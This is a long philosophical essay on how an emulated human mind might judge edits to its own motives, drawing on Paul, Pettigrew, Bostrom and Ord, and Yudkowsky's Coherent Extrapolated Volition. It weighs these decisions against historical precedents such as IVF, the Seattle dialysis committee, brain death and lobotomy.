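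People can usually find out later whether an ordinary decision was a good one. Someone who moves to a cold city and hates it learns that she made a mistake. But if she also removes her dislike of the cold, she will be content there whether or not the move was a good idea.

Other people may disagree with the emulated person's verdict. Suppose her brother died three years ago and she is thinking of deleting her grief. Beforehand, she feels that this would betray him. Afterwards, she feels relieved and can't see why she hesitated, but his widow finds the change chilling. The widow isn't neutral either, since she has lost the one person who shared her grief.

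The same could happen if the emulated person removed her boredom so she could watch over a distant star for a thousand years, or removed her partiality to friends so she could share resources evenly with strangers. Strangers would probably approve of the second edit, but her friends would not.

### Finding out what the edited life is like

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, the philosopher L. A. Paul argued that people can't make some major choices rationally in the way they usually try to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Transformative Experience*, she calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could only learn by going through it, and also changes their core preferences or goals. Her standard example is becoming a parent, and she also uses the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

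Bykvist's (2015) review of *Transformative Experience* sets out Paul's argument in the book. To choose between futures by what each would be like for her, a person has to know how much she would value living through each one, which requires knowing what it would be like. If a future is radically different from anything she has experienced, she can't know that until she is living in it, so she can't compare her options. Paul draws the same conclusion about having a child in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. If people choose by imagining what parenthood would be like for them, their choice isn't rational, whether or not they have the child.

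Paul suggests asking instead whether one wants to discover what the new life is like, good or bad. Bykvist objects that many people, including him, don't care about such discoveries. He also thinks Paul overstates how much a person needs to know. Reports by vampires, for instance, could give someone good evidence that she would enjoy being a vampire, even if she doesn't know what it is like. He thinks the real difficulty is that these choices change people's deepest values.

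The case of the emulated person supports Bykvist. She could start a copy of herself that can't feel boredom, let it watch the star for a year, and then ask it how the year went. This would be better evidence than anything a prospective parent can get from other parents. The encyclopedia describes the philosopher Sarah Moss's worry that you can't use statistics about other people to predict your own experience if you may be unusual in some relevant way. That worry doesn't apply to a copy, because it is unusual in all the same ways as the original.

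Suppose the copy reports that the year was peaceful and that it doesn't want its boredom back. The emulated person can believe this and still not know whether to make the edit. Her boredom drives her to look for new friends and new problems, and the copy no longer minds having neither. She now knows what the edited life is like, but she and the copy value it differently.

Paul's question of whether one wants to discover what a change would be like doesn't help in judging changes to one's own motives. Losing all concern for other people would also be a discovery, so curiosity is as strong a reason for that change as for any other. A temporary copy could also satisfy the curiosity without making the change permanent.

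### Giving each self a vote

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew starts from the change in values. In Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a draft of a book he published in 2019, he treats a person as something like a company whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self is the chief executive, and she makes decisions on behalf of them all. If *U* is how highly each self rates the life that an option leads to, and the weights *w* add up to 1, the value of an option is

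*V* = *w*(past) × *U*(past) + *w*(present) × *U*(present) + *w*(future) × *U*(future).

When the results are uncertain, she goes by the expected value of *V*.

Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has to choose between becoming a police officer and a conservation officer. She doesn't much like the conformity of police work, but psychologists have found that police training makes people value conformity more. Suppose her past and present selves rate the police career at 2, and the self she would become in the police rates it at 18. All her selves rate the conservation career at 6. If each self gets equal weight, the police career scores (2 + 2 + 18)/3, or about 7.3, so she should join the police. The same is true whenever her future self's weight is above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2), or a quarter.

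Pettigrew rejects a requirement of equal weights, partly because it favors changing one's values to fit the world. With the same numbers, the requirement implies that someone who could either make her society less oppressive or learn to love the oppression should learn to love it. He calls this conclusion monstrous.

This problem is worse for an emulated person who can edit herself. Training can change Aneri only so far, but an emulated person can set her own level of contentment. Suppose she rates a thousand years of watching the star at 2 and her present life at 6. If the edit would make her rate the watching at 402, it wins as long as her future self's rating gets a weight above 4/400, or 1 per cent. For any fixed weight above zero, a high enough level of artificial contentment will make the edit win.

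Pettigrew proposes that a future self should get less weight the further its values are from her present ones. He thinks this prevents a future self from deciding the choice by being extreme, because its weight falls as its enthusiasm grows. But that depends on how fast the weight falls. Let *w* be the future self's weight and *d* the gap between the two selves' ratings of the edited life, which is 400 here. She makes the edit if *w* × *d* is more than 4. If *w* is 1/(1 + *d*), then *w* × *d* never reaches 1, so she always refuses. If *w* is 1/(1 + √*d*), then *w* × *d* is about 19, so she makes the edit. Both formulas give less weight to more distant selves, and Pettigrew's general principle doesn't specify which to use.

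The ratings also have to be comparable on a common scale. Paul has questioned whether people can make such comparisons even within one life, and she objects to treating one's future selves as if they were other people. Comparing an edited mind with its original would be especially hard. Even if a technician made the edited self report a 402, or feel an intensity no human has felt, it would be unclear why that should count for more than the original's 6.

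In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), Pettigrew adds that people have something like a moral duty to give some weight to their future selves, whom their decisions affect, and to past selves whose sacrifices they benefit from. The duty to past selves seems right for partiality to friends. If the emulated person spent ten years maintaining a friendship through illness and quarrels, the self who did that has some claim against an edit that would make her care no more about the friend than about a stranger. The duty to future selves is harder to apply because the edited self will exist only if she makes the edit, and if she doesn't, nobody will have a complaint.

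### Being glad afterwards

People often reason that they should do something because they'll be glad they did. Pettigrew thinks this reasoning is always mistaken, and one of his cases shows why. Deborah wants a child but has a virus. If she conceives now, the child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty, but if she waits three months there will be no such risk. She would love the child she conceived now and be glad she hadn't waited. But she would be equally glad of the child she had by waiting, so her future gladness doesn't favour either choice, while her present preference for a healthy child favours waiting.

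An emulated person who deletes her grief will be glad she did, and if she keeps it she may well be glad that she still misses her brother. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, discuss a similar problem in law and public policy, where officials may try to respect people's own judgment of what makes them better off. This standard can fail to settle life-changing choices, because people might be happy with either result. Pettigrew explains in a later paper on nudges that when officials steer people into a life-changing experience, those people may approve of the steering only because the experience changed their values.

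Regret is no better as a guide. Another of Pettigrew's characters, Cheragh, wants to write a novel, but writing it would raise her literary standards so far that the book would disappoint her. Her disappointment would not prove that she shouldn't write it. Similarly, if an emulated person made herself more honest, she might be ashamed of much of her past, but that shame would hardly show that the edit was a mistake.

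Pettigrew would have the emulated person ask how satisfied she would be with each life while living it. He imagines a diner choosing between two pills. The first would make him love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, but he would then eat sorbet. The second would make him hate both, the ice cream slightly less, and he would then eat ice cream. He should obviously take the first pill, although he will wish he were eating ice cream. The example is convincing because only the diner's enjoyment is at stake. The same comparison could favour an edit that made the emulated person indifferent to her friends and blissful on her own, even though her friends matter for more than the enjoyment they give her.

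A commenter on the 2025 post that proposed uploading as a route to safe AI expected a sped-up copy of a person to drift quickly from the original, since the commenter's own values had changed in ten years at normal speed. The post's author replied that people usually endorse the way their values change, so drift isn't necessarily bad. The commenter guessed that about 70 per cent of this endorsement is a tautology, because people value what they now value, another 20 per cent is a habit of justifying the past, and only 10 per cent is real consistency, meaning that the earlier self would have approved of the change too.

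The author answered that people's minds are much more stable once they grow up, and found it hard to imagine hating a past self enough to let him be killed. The commenter thought that adult preferences keep changing for decades and that people are bad at predicting them. The commenter could imagine a few hundred years of drift producing a future self who would seem horrifying.

The commenter's argument is stronger. The author's affection for his past self gives reason to expect that an emulated person would protect her original, which was the post's main concern. But someone can be fond of her younger self and still have changed for the worse. The percentages are only guesses, though an emulated person could get better evidence by restoring a copy saved before the edit and asking it whether it approved. The edit could not have caused the copy's approval. If the copy disapproved, she would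 still have to find out whether it had different values or just didn't know what she had learned since. If she spent a month persuading it, she might change it too, and its opinion would no longer be independent.

### Attachment to the present setting

A saved copy might also object to an edit only because it is used to the way it is. The best-known evidence for this kind of attachment comes from studies of Robert Nozick's 1974 thought experiment about an experience machine, which could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in, and many philosophers concluded that people care about more than how their lives feel.

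In a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine thought experiment. He asked students to imagine learning that they had been in the machine all along and could now leave. 87 per cent chose to stay when told that their real life was in a maximum-security prison, compared with 46 per cent when told nothing specific about their real life and 50 per cent when told that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. If people refuse to plug in only because they want to live in reality, almost all of the last two groups should have chosen to leave.

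In 2014, Dan Weijers compared a scenario close to Nozick's with one that had no obvious starting point. In the first, 84 per cent of participants refused the machine. In the second, a stranger called Boris had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and now had to choose one for good. Fifty-five per cent thought the machine was better for Boris. But the scenarios also differ in whom the choice is for, and people may recommend an easy life to a stranger that they would not choose for themselves. The difference between the answers therefore can't be attributed entirely to attachment to the present.

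Such attachment is not always a bias. Someone who learns that her life has been an illusion may want to stay in it because everyone she loves is part of it. The emulated person could have a similar reason to keep her partiality to her friends, but it is harder to think of a reason to keep exactly her present amount of boredom.

People are also more attached to some traits than to others. In four studies reported in 2008, Jason Riis, Joseph Simmons and Geoffrey Goodwin examined whether healthy young people would take drugs to improve their abilities. Participants were much more reluctant to improve traits they considered fundamental to who they were. Only about one in ten would take a pill to become kinder, while far more would take one for alertness or memory. This fits later research, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in which people considered moral character and personality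 the most central parts of the self.

That reluctance might stop an emulated person from casually editing out her kindness, but it would also stop her from making herself kinder. It is also easy to get around. Riis and colleagues found that people were more willing to take a drug for a fundamental trait when an advertisement said it would enable them to be who they were, rather than make them more than who they were. A memo proposing to delete her grief could describe the edit as letting her be herself again.

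In 2006 Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test as a way to check for status quo bias. If someone thinks it would be bad to raise some trait, she should also consider whether it would be good to lower it. If she thinks that would be bad too, she should explain why the present level is best. If she can't, she probably prefers it only because it is the present level.

The test works fairly well for boredom. Suppose the emulated person doesn't want to get bored either half as easily or twice as easily. Evolution may have tuned human boredom to a useful level for creatures who lived a few decades and had to find food, but that doesn't explain why the same level would suit someone who may live for a million years. She could still point to the risk of a botched edit, which Bostrom and Ord would accept as a reason for caution.

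The reversal test treats objections to both increasing and decreasing a trait as a sign of status quo bias. It gives the wrong result when the trait is one of the values a person judges with. Someone who cares about her friends will object to caring much less, and also to caring so much more that she would rob strangers for them. Someone with a different degree of partiality would object to both changes from her own level. By this test both would count as biased, though each is only applying her values.

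Bostrom and Ord's second version, the double reversal test, does better here. They imagine that a chemical in the water is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and that people take a permanent therapy that exactly offsets the damage. Years later the chemical starts to disappear, so the therapy will leave everyone cleverer than before. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water to prevent this, which suggests that people who oppose raising intelligence directly are attached to the present level for its own sake.

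The emulated person could imagine that a hardware fault makes her twice as easily bored and a patch cancels this effect. Once engineers fix the fault, the patch will make her half as easily bored as she is now unless she removes it. She might well keep it. If the fault and the patch had instead affected her love for her friends, she would probably remove the patch at once. In both cases she decides while her motives are still at their original strength, so the edit hasn't yet affected her judgment. But she learns only what her present values support, and those could be mistaken.

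### Fifty small edits

A person may accept in small steps a change to her motives that she would refuse all at once. Scott Alexander's 2012 essay *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* gives the example of Gandhi, who would refuse any amount of money to take a pill that made him want to kill people. But he might accept a million dollars to take a pill that made him 1 per cent less reluctant to kill, since he would still be a pacifist and could give the money to charity. After five pills he has five million dollars and 95 per cent of his reluctance, which is as far as he originally meant to go. But when he decides about the sixth pill, he is slightly less of a pacifist than he was when he set that limit. If he is always comfortable with becoming a little more violent than he currently is, he will end up murdering people.

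Suppose each edit that the emulated person approves keeps 95 per cent of her concern for others. After *n* edits she has 0.95ⁿ of it left, or 60 per cent after ten edits and about 8 per cent after fifty. Each edit removes only a twentieth of the concern she has at the time, so none looks alarming to her when she approves it. Measured against her original concern, the losses shrink, from five percentage points at the first edit to less than half a point at the fiftieth.

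Pettigrew's rule of giving less weight to distant selves doesn't prevent this. If someone offered her all fifty edits at once, she would give the final self little weight because it would be so different from her, and she would refuse. When she considers the edits one at a time, each next self is similar to her current one, so she gives it nearly full weight. If she can foresee that each later self will accept the next offer, she should treat the first edit as a decision about all fifty, but she may not know that more offers are coming.

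Refusing every small change would be too strict. The encyclopedia points out that love also works in small steps. A smile, a coffee or a dinner transforms nobody, but after decades together a couple may have values and plans that neither could have imagined at the start, and few people think they should have refused the early steps.

Alexander suggests setting a limit in advance. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills or, if he doesn't trust himself, give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if he takes a sixth. An emulated person could have someone else hold the key to her editor. The key-holder would compare each proposed version with the original rather than with the version just before it. If she must keep at least 90 per cent of her original concern for others, she can have two edits, which leave 90.25 per cent, but not a third.

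The key-holder has to be willing to refuse the emulated person. In Derek Parfit's example, a young Russian socialist expects to inherit large estates and signs a document that will give the land to the peasants. He is afraid he will lose his ideals, so he arranges that only his wife can revoke the document, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he does ask, years later, Parfit thinks she should keep her promise. The older man can't release her from it, in Parfit's view, because in a morally important sense he is not the man to whom she made it. A copy of the emulated person would be a poor key-holder if the copy had been making the same edits.

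Any limit such as 90 per cent is arbitrary, and a later self at the limit will see little difference between 90 and 89. She should choose the limit before the first edit, while she still has all her original concern, and ask at what level she would trust the resulting person with everything that person will control. A limit that is safe for someone who runs a shop may be much too loose for someone who runs a galaxy. She could also rule out any reduction. She would lose the benefits of a few harmless edits, but a total ban is much easier to defend than a rule that allows some reductions.

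Someone also has to measure her concern for others, and the measure could miss a gradual change in who she counts as a person. A strict limit would also preserve her original faults. If she began with a contempt for some group of people that she had never noticed in herself, the key-holder would protect it. For changes that might be improvements, she could make each edit temporary, so that her old settings return after a month unless the key-holder and a saved copy of her original self both agree to keep the new ones. The old settings would return by default because her edited self might never want to ask for them back.

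### Selecting better minds in slow rounds

Motives could also change as a side effect of attempts to improve something else. Some AI safety researchers have discussed making emulated people more intelligent by selection. Engineers would make many copies of a mind, alter each one slightly at random, keep the copies that did best on intelligence tests, and repeat the process with those. They would not need to understand how the brain produces intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote a book about a society of emulated people, doubts that this would achieve much, because brains are complicated and most random changes would do harm. But people can function surprisingly well after surgeons remove half their brain.

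The danger is that engineers who don't understand the brain can't tell what else they are changing. Suppose each round of changes moves a mind's compassion by one point on a scale of 100. If the direction is random each time, the typical net change after 100 rounds is about √100, or 10 points. But if colder minds do slightly better on the tests, perhaps because they spend less time worrying about the failed copies, every round could lower compassion, for a total loss of 100 points.

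Supporters suggest leaving a long time between rounds of enhancement. Each generation, somewhat more intelligent than the last, could then study how to make the next round less likely to change its values. The process might eventually produce minds that could improve themselves with almost no further drift in values. Another suggestion is to stop after a modest improvement and have the more intelligent minds work directly on AI safety. Both plans require everyone with the technology to be patient. A group that skipped the pauses would get ahead, so supporters would prefer strict regulation or even a monopoly.

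Slow rounds give people more time to notice drift, but those people will already have drifted themselves. A generation that had lost a tenth of its compassion would be checking the next for further loss. Each round would also create many psychologically damaged copies, and people horrified by this harm would not volunteer. The minds taking part would therefore be less troubled by it than most people are, right from the start.

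The result could be worse than a mind with no human values. A machine that cared nothing about people would have no reason to keep them alive in order to hurt them. But human brains are capable of cruelty as well as compassion, and one critic of the proposal feared a mind that still wanted people around and enjoyed power over them, but no longer felt pity.

Engineers could guard against this by keeping the original person running, unaltered, and letting her reject any generation whose values she disliked. She would judge reliably in the early rounds, when the new minds were only a little cleverer than she was, but later she would have to judge minds that could predict what she wanted to hear.

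## What earlier decisions without precedent show

For some real decisions, we can compare what people first thought with what people thought fifty years later, which nobody can do for an emulated person's first judgment of an edit or a plan for a galaxy. Several times in the twentieth century, doctors did something that no culture had dealt with before, and other people had to judge it without any custom to go by.

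### The first test-tube baby

Doctors perform in vitro fertilisation (IVF) by taking an egg from a woman's ovary, fertilising it in a dish and placing the embryo in her womb. In 1969, before the first IVF birth, most Americans in a Harris poll thought producing test-tube babies was "against God's will", according to Ronald Bailey's *Reason* column *From Yuck to Yippee*. In the 1970s the US government suspended federal funding for the research, and Congress considered outlawing it.

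Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, was born in England on 25 July 1978. Less than two weeks later, Gallup interviewers described the procedure to American adults and told them that some people opposed it as "not natural", while others favoured it because it would let a husband and wife have a child when they otherwise could not. Sixty per cent were closer to the favourable view and 27 per cent to the opposing view, and 53 per cent said they would use IVF themselves. The Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US health department, reprinted the results in an appendix to *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979).

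Weber's *Pandora's Baby*, a review of Robin Marantz Henig's history of IVF, treats the 1969 and 1978 surveys as the same poll. But different firms asked different questions, and Gallup's question mentioned the benefit to a married couple. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Happy Birthday Louise* accuses some people of rewriting history, and recalls that the first reaction to the birth was joy. Alarm probably fell between 1969 and 1978, but these polls can't show by how much.

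The public was also more cautious in 1978 than Gallup's 60 per cent suggests. Harris interviewed 1,501 American women that week. Eighty-five per cent thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, but only 21 per cent would have offered it to unmarried couples. Sixty-three per cent wanted to prohibit it until researchers had tested its effect on birth defects. That caution was sensible, because the British team had reported only four pregnancies from 32 attempts, and two had ended in miscarriage. After eleven public hearings, the Ethics Advisory Board called the research "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted".

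Millions of children have since been born through IVF, and most of the fear about its safety has gone as a result. In Gallup's May 2024 survey, *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, 82 per cent of respondents called IVF morally acceptable and 10 per cent called it wrong.

Opinion about discarding embryos seems to have hardly changed. In 1978, 45 per cent of the women Harris interviewed would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one, and 40 per cent would not. In 2024, 49 per cent of Americans thought it moral to destroy frozen IVF embryos and 43 per cent disagreed. The questions differ, so the comparison is rough. A plausible reason for the stability is that nobody can observe whether discarding an embryo wronged it, as they can observe that a child is healthy. Many people still have no firm view. In AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access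 to IVF* (2024), four in ten neither favoured nor opposed a law against destroying the embryos.

### Seven people decide who gets dialysis

In 1960 the Seattle physician Belding Scribner and his colleagues found a way to connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly. People with kidney failure could now live for years, but patients far outnumbered machines. Scribner (2002) recalls that a committee of physicians first decided who was medically and psychiatrically suitable. Seven anonymous people then chose among those patients. The county medical society had selected them as a "microcosm of society-at-large", according to University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*. They were a lawyer, a banker, a labour leader, a housewife, a minister, a government official and a surgeon.

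According to Futility Closet's *The Seattle God Committee* (2011), the seven committee members considered whether a candidate had a job, dependent children, an education, a record of achievement and the potential to help others. They also weighed the candidate's personality and the family's strengths. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reports that this system disadvantaged wives, unmarried people, people of colour, and anyone artistic or a little eccentric.

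Most of these criteria are reasonable in some settings. Employers ask about achievements, and people rightly worry about what will happen to a patient's small children. The committee decided who would live using judgments that work tolerably well for hiring and charity. Although its members had seven different occupations, they apparently shared much the same idea of a good life.

*Life* magazine made the committee famous in 1962, and critics objected to comparing the worth of human beings. Ten years later Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, which ended the need to choose among patients. The American Medical Association's *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022) now rejects social worth as a basis for allocation.

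Money may have done as much as moral insight to end the practice. The Center for Bioethics & Human Dignity's *When Will We Ever Learn?* describes a South African committee that applied similar criteria to 2,442 dialysis patients and rejected nearly 53 per cent of them. Seattle's method is easier to condemn when there are enough machines. But the later judgment against it has been partly tested, because donated organs are still scarce and American rules for allocating them don't rank patients by their value to society.

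### Dead with a beating heart

For most of history, a person's brain died within minutes of the heart stopping, so it didn't matter which of the two people meant by death. Respirators changed this by keeping the heart beating after the brain had died. In 1958 the Supreme Court of Arkansas considered the case of a car accident that had killed a man and left his wife in a coma for 17 days. The court dismissed a claim that she had died in the crash with him, stating that "one breathing, though unconscious, is not dead".

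Ten years later, *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968), by an ad hoc committee of Harvard Medical School, proposed that a patient whose brain had permanently stopped working should count as dead. Doctors were to check that the patient did not respond even to intense pain, did not move or breathe unaided, and had no reflexes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would confirm the diagnosis. Doctors also had to repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and rule out very low body temperature and sedative drugs, which can imitate the condition.

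The committee gave two reasons for needing a new definition. Patients in irreversible coma were a burden on their families and on hospitals short of beds, and the old criteria could cause controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants. Both reasons show why it would be useful to call the patients dead, but they aren't evidence that they are dead. The committee also argued that an organ with no possibility of functioning again is dead for all practical purposes. That supports saying the brain is dead, but it leaves open whether the person is.

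The committee's advice on timing shows how much depended on the definition of death. It recommended that doctors declare death before turning off the respirator, because otherwise they would be turning it off on someone who was legally still alive.

Brain death is now legal death in all 50 states. De Georgia, in *History of brain death as death*, finds that the concept is widely accepted throughout the world but many of the controversies remain unsettled. In the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky* (2018), the ethicist Robert Truog discusses why people still argue about it. One source of renewed doubt was the case of Jahi McMath, a California girl whose family contested her diagnosis for nearly five years. The abstract of *Beecher Dépassé* (2018) mentions critics in medicine and philosophy who question the idea behind the Harvard proposal.

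After half a century, people mostly agree on what doctors may do but still disagree about whether the patients are dead. If the word "dead" had no settled meaning for such patients, the Harvard committee made a decision that nobody can discover to be correct or incorrect. An emulated person who pays to store idle copies would have a similar motive for deciding that the copies are already dead. The committee tried to limit the influence of such motives by recommending that doctors involved in a transplant should not be the ones to declare the donor dead.

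### A Nobel Prize for lobotomy

In 1935 the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began treating mental illness by having a surgeon destroy some of the connections to patients' frontal lobes. He soon reported that seven of his first 20 patients had recovered, seven had improved and six were unchanged, but he had followed them for only weeks. José Sobral Cid, the psychiatrist who had supplied some of these patients, thought they came back diminished and refused to send more.

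The operation spread anyway. Moniz shared the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1949 for discovering its therapeutic value in certain psychoses. American surgeons performed roughly 5,000 lobotomies that year, and tens of thousands in all.

Doctors had reasons to accept lobotomy. Asylums were overcrowded, doctors had few other treatments, and some agitated patients became calm enough to go home. But many patients also lost their initiative and much of their emotional life, and some died. The Soviet Union banned the operation in 1950. Elsewhere its use declined after the mid-1950s, when doctors had the first effective antipsychotic drug. As with dialysis, having an alternative made it easier to reject the old practice. Most people now regard the widespread use of lobotomy as a disgrace.

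The alarm about IVF was largely mistaken, at least about the children, but doctors permitted lobotomy far too readily. Of these cases, lobotomy is the closest to editing one's own motives. Doctors counted calm as improvement, and the operation could produce calm by damaging the patient's capacity to want things. A patient who had lost her initiative was unlikely to complain about losing it. Her family might notice the loss but also be relieved that she had stopped screaming.

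### Whether repugnance is wise

In 1997, soon after scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep, the bioethicist Leon Kass argued against human cloning in an essay called *The Wisdom of Repugnance*. He wrote that in crucial cases repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it". His examples included father-daughter incest and eating human flesh. Few people can fully justify their horror at these acts, and Kass did not think this made the horror suspect. He granted that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them, though he added that this is not always for the better.

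Kass had been alarmed before, in *Making Babies*, a 1972 essay in The Public Interest which warned that the technological conquest of nature would soon turn against man himself. Bailey thinks the public reacted to IVF as it typically reacts to new technology, first with fear and loathing and then with a warm embrace. He gives contraception as another example. Under an 1873 law, Americans who distributed birth control could get up to five years' hard labour, and in 1915 a man went to jail over a copy of his wife's pamphlet on family limitation.

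These examples show that repugnance can be mistaken, sometimes cruelly. They don't show how often this happens, because Bailey chose cases in which repugnance faded and Kass chose cases in which it lasted. An emulated person could reasonably treat her own repugnance as a reason to look for a harm she has missed, and give it less weight if a long search finds nothing. She should be equally wary when she feels no repugnance, because many of the doctors who approved of lobotomy felt pity for their patients and thought they were helping.

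### Why later agreement is weak evidence

We have so far judged earlier verdicts by later ones, but a later verdict may be more accepting only because people have got used to the practice. The Conversation's *Scared of CRISPR?* argues that Americans have become complacent about reproductive technology, reacting less to each breakthrough even as the techniques have become more powerful.

The best measurement of the trend comes from Australia, where Kovacs, Morgan and Wood reviewed 14 polls for *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology*. Support for IVF for infertile married couples rose from 77 per cent in 1981 to 86 per cent in 2001. The rise could mean that experience had corrected a mistake, or that people had become used to IVF.

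An invented example shows how little acceptance proves. Suppose a new practice is as likely to be wrong as not. People will eventually accept it with a probability of 90 per cent if it is harmless, and 70 per cent if it is wrong but its victims can't complain. Learning that people have accepted it raises the probability that it is harmless from 50 per cent to only

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56 per cent.

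If people eventually reject the practice instead, the probability that it was wrong rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 75 per cent. Rejection is stronger evidence than acceptance here because it goes against habit and status quo bias. By this reasoning, the later condemnation of lobotomy is stronger evidence than the later acceptance of IVF.

Familiarity can't fully explain support for IVF, since Gallup found that a majority supported it within two weeks of the first IVF birth, when hardly anyone had had time to get used to it. But these early answers may not have been settled views. Levin (2008) observes that pollsters who look closely at opinion on bioethics find that people know little about the facts, admit it, and have highly malleable opinions.

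### What made correction possible

Several conditions helped people notice and correct mistakes in these cases. IVF and dialysis affected few people at first. Parents could see that their children were healthy, and readers of *Life* could see how the Seattle committee worked. Many people independent of the inventors had years to criticise them. Hospitals could stop a practice, although stopping lobotomies did not help people who had already had one.

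Lobotomy lacked some of these conditions, and surgeons had operated on thousands of people before most doctors turned against it. The most obvious result was a quiet patient, which looked like success.

An emulated person would meet the conditions to very different degrees in her three choices.

| Condition | Editing her motives | Creating minds | Dividing galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few affected at first | Yes, if she tries the edit on one copy | Only if she limits the number | Only if she starts with a small share |
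| Visible results | Partly, since a lost motive can look like peace of mind | Partly, since she can design minds to report that they are happy | Hardly, since news from other galaxies takes millions of years |
| Many judges | Yes, if she lets other people judge | Yes, if they aren't all her copies | Few, if she holds all the power |
| Years of time | Yes, because an edit can wait | Yes before she starts them, but afterwards any suffering continues while she thinks | Yes, unless rivals hurry her |
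| Reversibility | Good, if someone else can restore her old version | Poor, because undoing the choice ends lives | Poor once settlers have left |

Human moral judgment is most reliable about editing, provided that someone other than the person who has changed checks the result, and least reliable about dividing up galaxies.

Many of the favourable entries depend on the emulated person restraining herself. The doctors needed less self-restraint, because Moniz could not have operated on a million people overnight and Seattle had places for only 17 patients. These limits gave other people time to object. The emulated person would have to set such limits for herself and keep to them even when she felt sure she was right.

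### No error rate

Although people chose wrongly in about half of these four cases, the sample is too small and too selective to show how often people get unprecedented choices wrong. People remember these cases because they caused scandals or changed medicine, and writers choose them with hindsight to make a point.

Two groups of cases are missing. When the first verdict on something new was obviously right, people had little to argue about and historians had little reason to write about it. When the first verdict was wrong and nobody found out, it looks like a success. Counting the first group would lower the error rate and counting the second would raise it, but nobody knows the size of either. If people made 1,000 first judgments in a century and later reversed 20 of them, with good reason each time, the rate of discovered error would be 2 per cent. The true rate could be far higher,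 especially for choices whose victims could not speak.

The cases were also only partly new. IVF ended in an ordinary baby with two parents, and people had already learned about babies by trial and error. The Seattle committee had to allocate a new machine, but shortages of that kind were familiar. Even if someone could calculate an error rate for decisions like these, an emulated person would have little reason to expect the same rate when deciding what to do with a galaxy.

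## Whether longer reflection would settle the answers, and how to act before it does

An emulated person does not have to act on her first judgment. If she ran fast enough, she could think about a galaxy for a thousand years of her own time before sending a ship, and a hundred copies could think about it alongside her. How much this would help depends on whether their thinking would converge on one answer. Convergence matters most for anti-realists, because they appeal to idealised values, which form a single standard only if reflection converges.

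### Fitting principles to verdicts

Philosophers usually reflect on a moral question by comparing general principles with their judgments about particular cases. When a principle and a judgment conflict, they revise whichever they find less convincing, and they continue until their principles and judgments fit together. John Rawls named this end point *reflective equilibrium* in 1971.

An exchange under another of Wei Dai's 2018 posts is an example of this method. Dai imagined a computer game in which seemingly sentient creatures have accidentally evolved. He asked whether the player may shut the game down, and whether it matters if she saves it first, never intends to resume it, or knows that identical creatures live in other copies of the game. A reader answered with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's principle that destroying the last copy of a mind is wrong because it deprives everyone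 else of irreplaceable knowledge and experience. On this principle, the player may stop a saved game if it might be resumed, and she may delete duplicates if she needs the space.

Dai tested Aaronson's principle on a universe of two isolated computers with one creature in each. One creature can press a button to blow up the other's computer for a small reward. The principle permits this, because the first creature never had access to the other's knowledge and so loses nothing. Dai then supposed that the first creature could read the other's mind, and that the other was suffering terribly with no end in sight. In that case, the principle favours keeping the sufferer running for the sake of its knowledge.

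Dai thought the creatures' own experiences had to count as well. The reader kept the principle but said it was meant for a range of real-life situations, not for every imaginable one. Reflection had exposed a weakness in the principle, but Dai and the reader repaired it differently, and each could reach an equilibrium. Rawls's method doesn't specify how much weight to give a simple, general principle when it conflicts with a verdict.

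### Predicting what people would want

Reflection takes more time and ability than people have. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should predict the result instead. The AI would combine a model of each living person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of the brain, with all its information about the world to work out what these people would want under better conditions.

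One condition is that people know more. Suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so in an obvious sense he wants box B. Two other conditions are that people think faster and are more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and believes he is protecting others. The AI can tell that his real motive is hatred, which Fred considers no reason to kill and hopes to outgrow, so it doesn't count the killing as something he wants. The AI must also predict how people would influence each other as they matured, since nobody would become the same person after making every decision "alone in a padded cell".

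Yudkowsky wanted the AI to first work out what people would want to replace this procedure with, rather than produce a plan for the galaxies. The replacement might be a better procedure, a constitution or no AI at all. The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agreed. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, gives the example that nearly everyone might want not to be turned into paperclips.

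Yudkowsky named three ways the prediction could fail to give a clear answer. *Spread* means the outcome is unpredictable, as when half of an emulated person's likely futures want a galaxy full of minds and the other half want it left alone. *Muddle* means her wishes contradict each other, as when she would refuse a banana if she got one and complain if she didn't. *Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At a short distance, she would agree once she heard the reasons, but at a long distance she would find the result incomprehensible.

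He called these measures ad hoc and offered no way to calculate them, but they are useful for an emulated person because muddle and spread require different responses. She might reduce muddle by thinking harder, but thinking can increase spread. This is especially so if she hasn't decided what kind of person to become, because hundreds of later decisions may depend on that choice.

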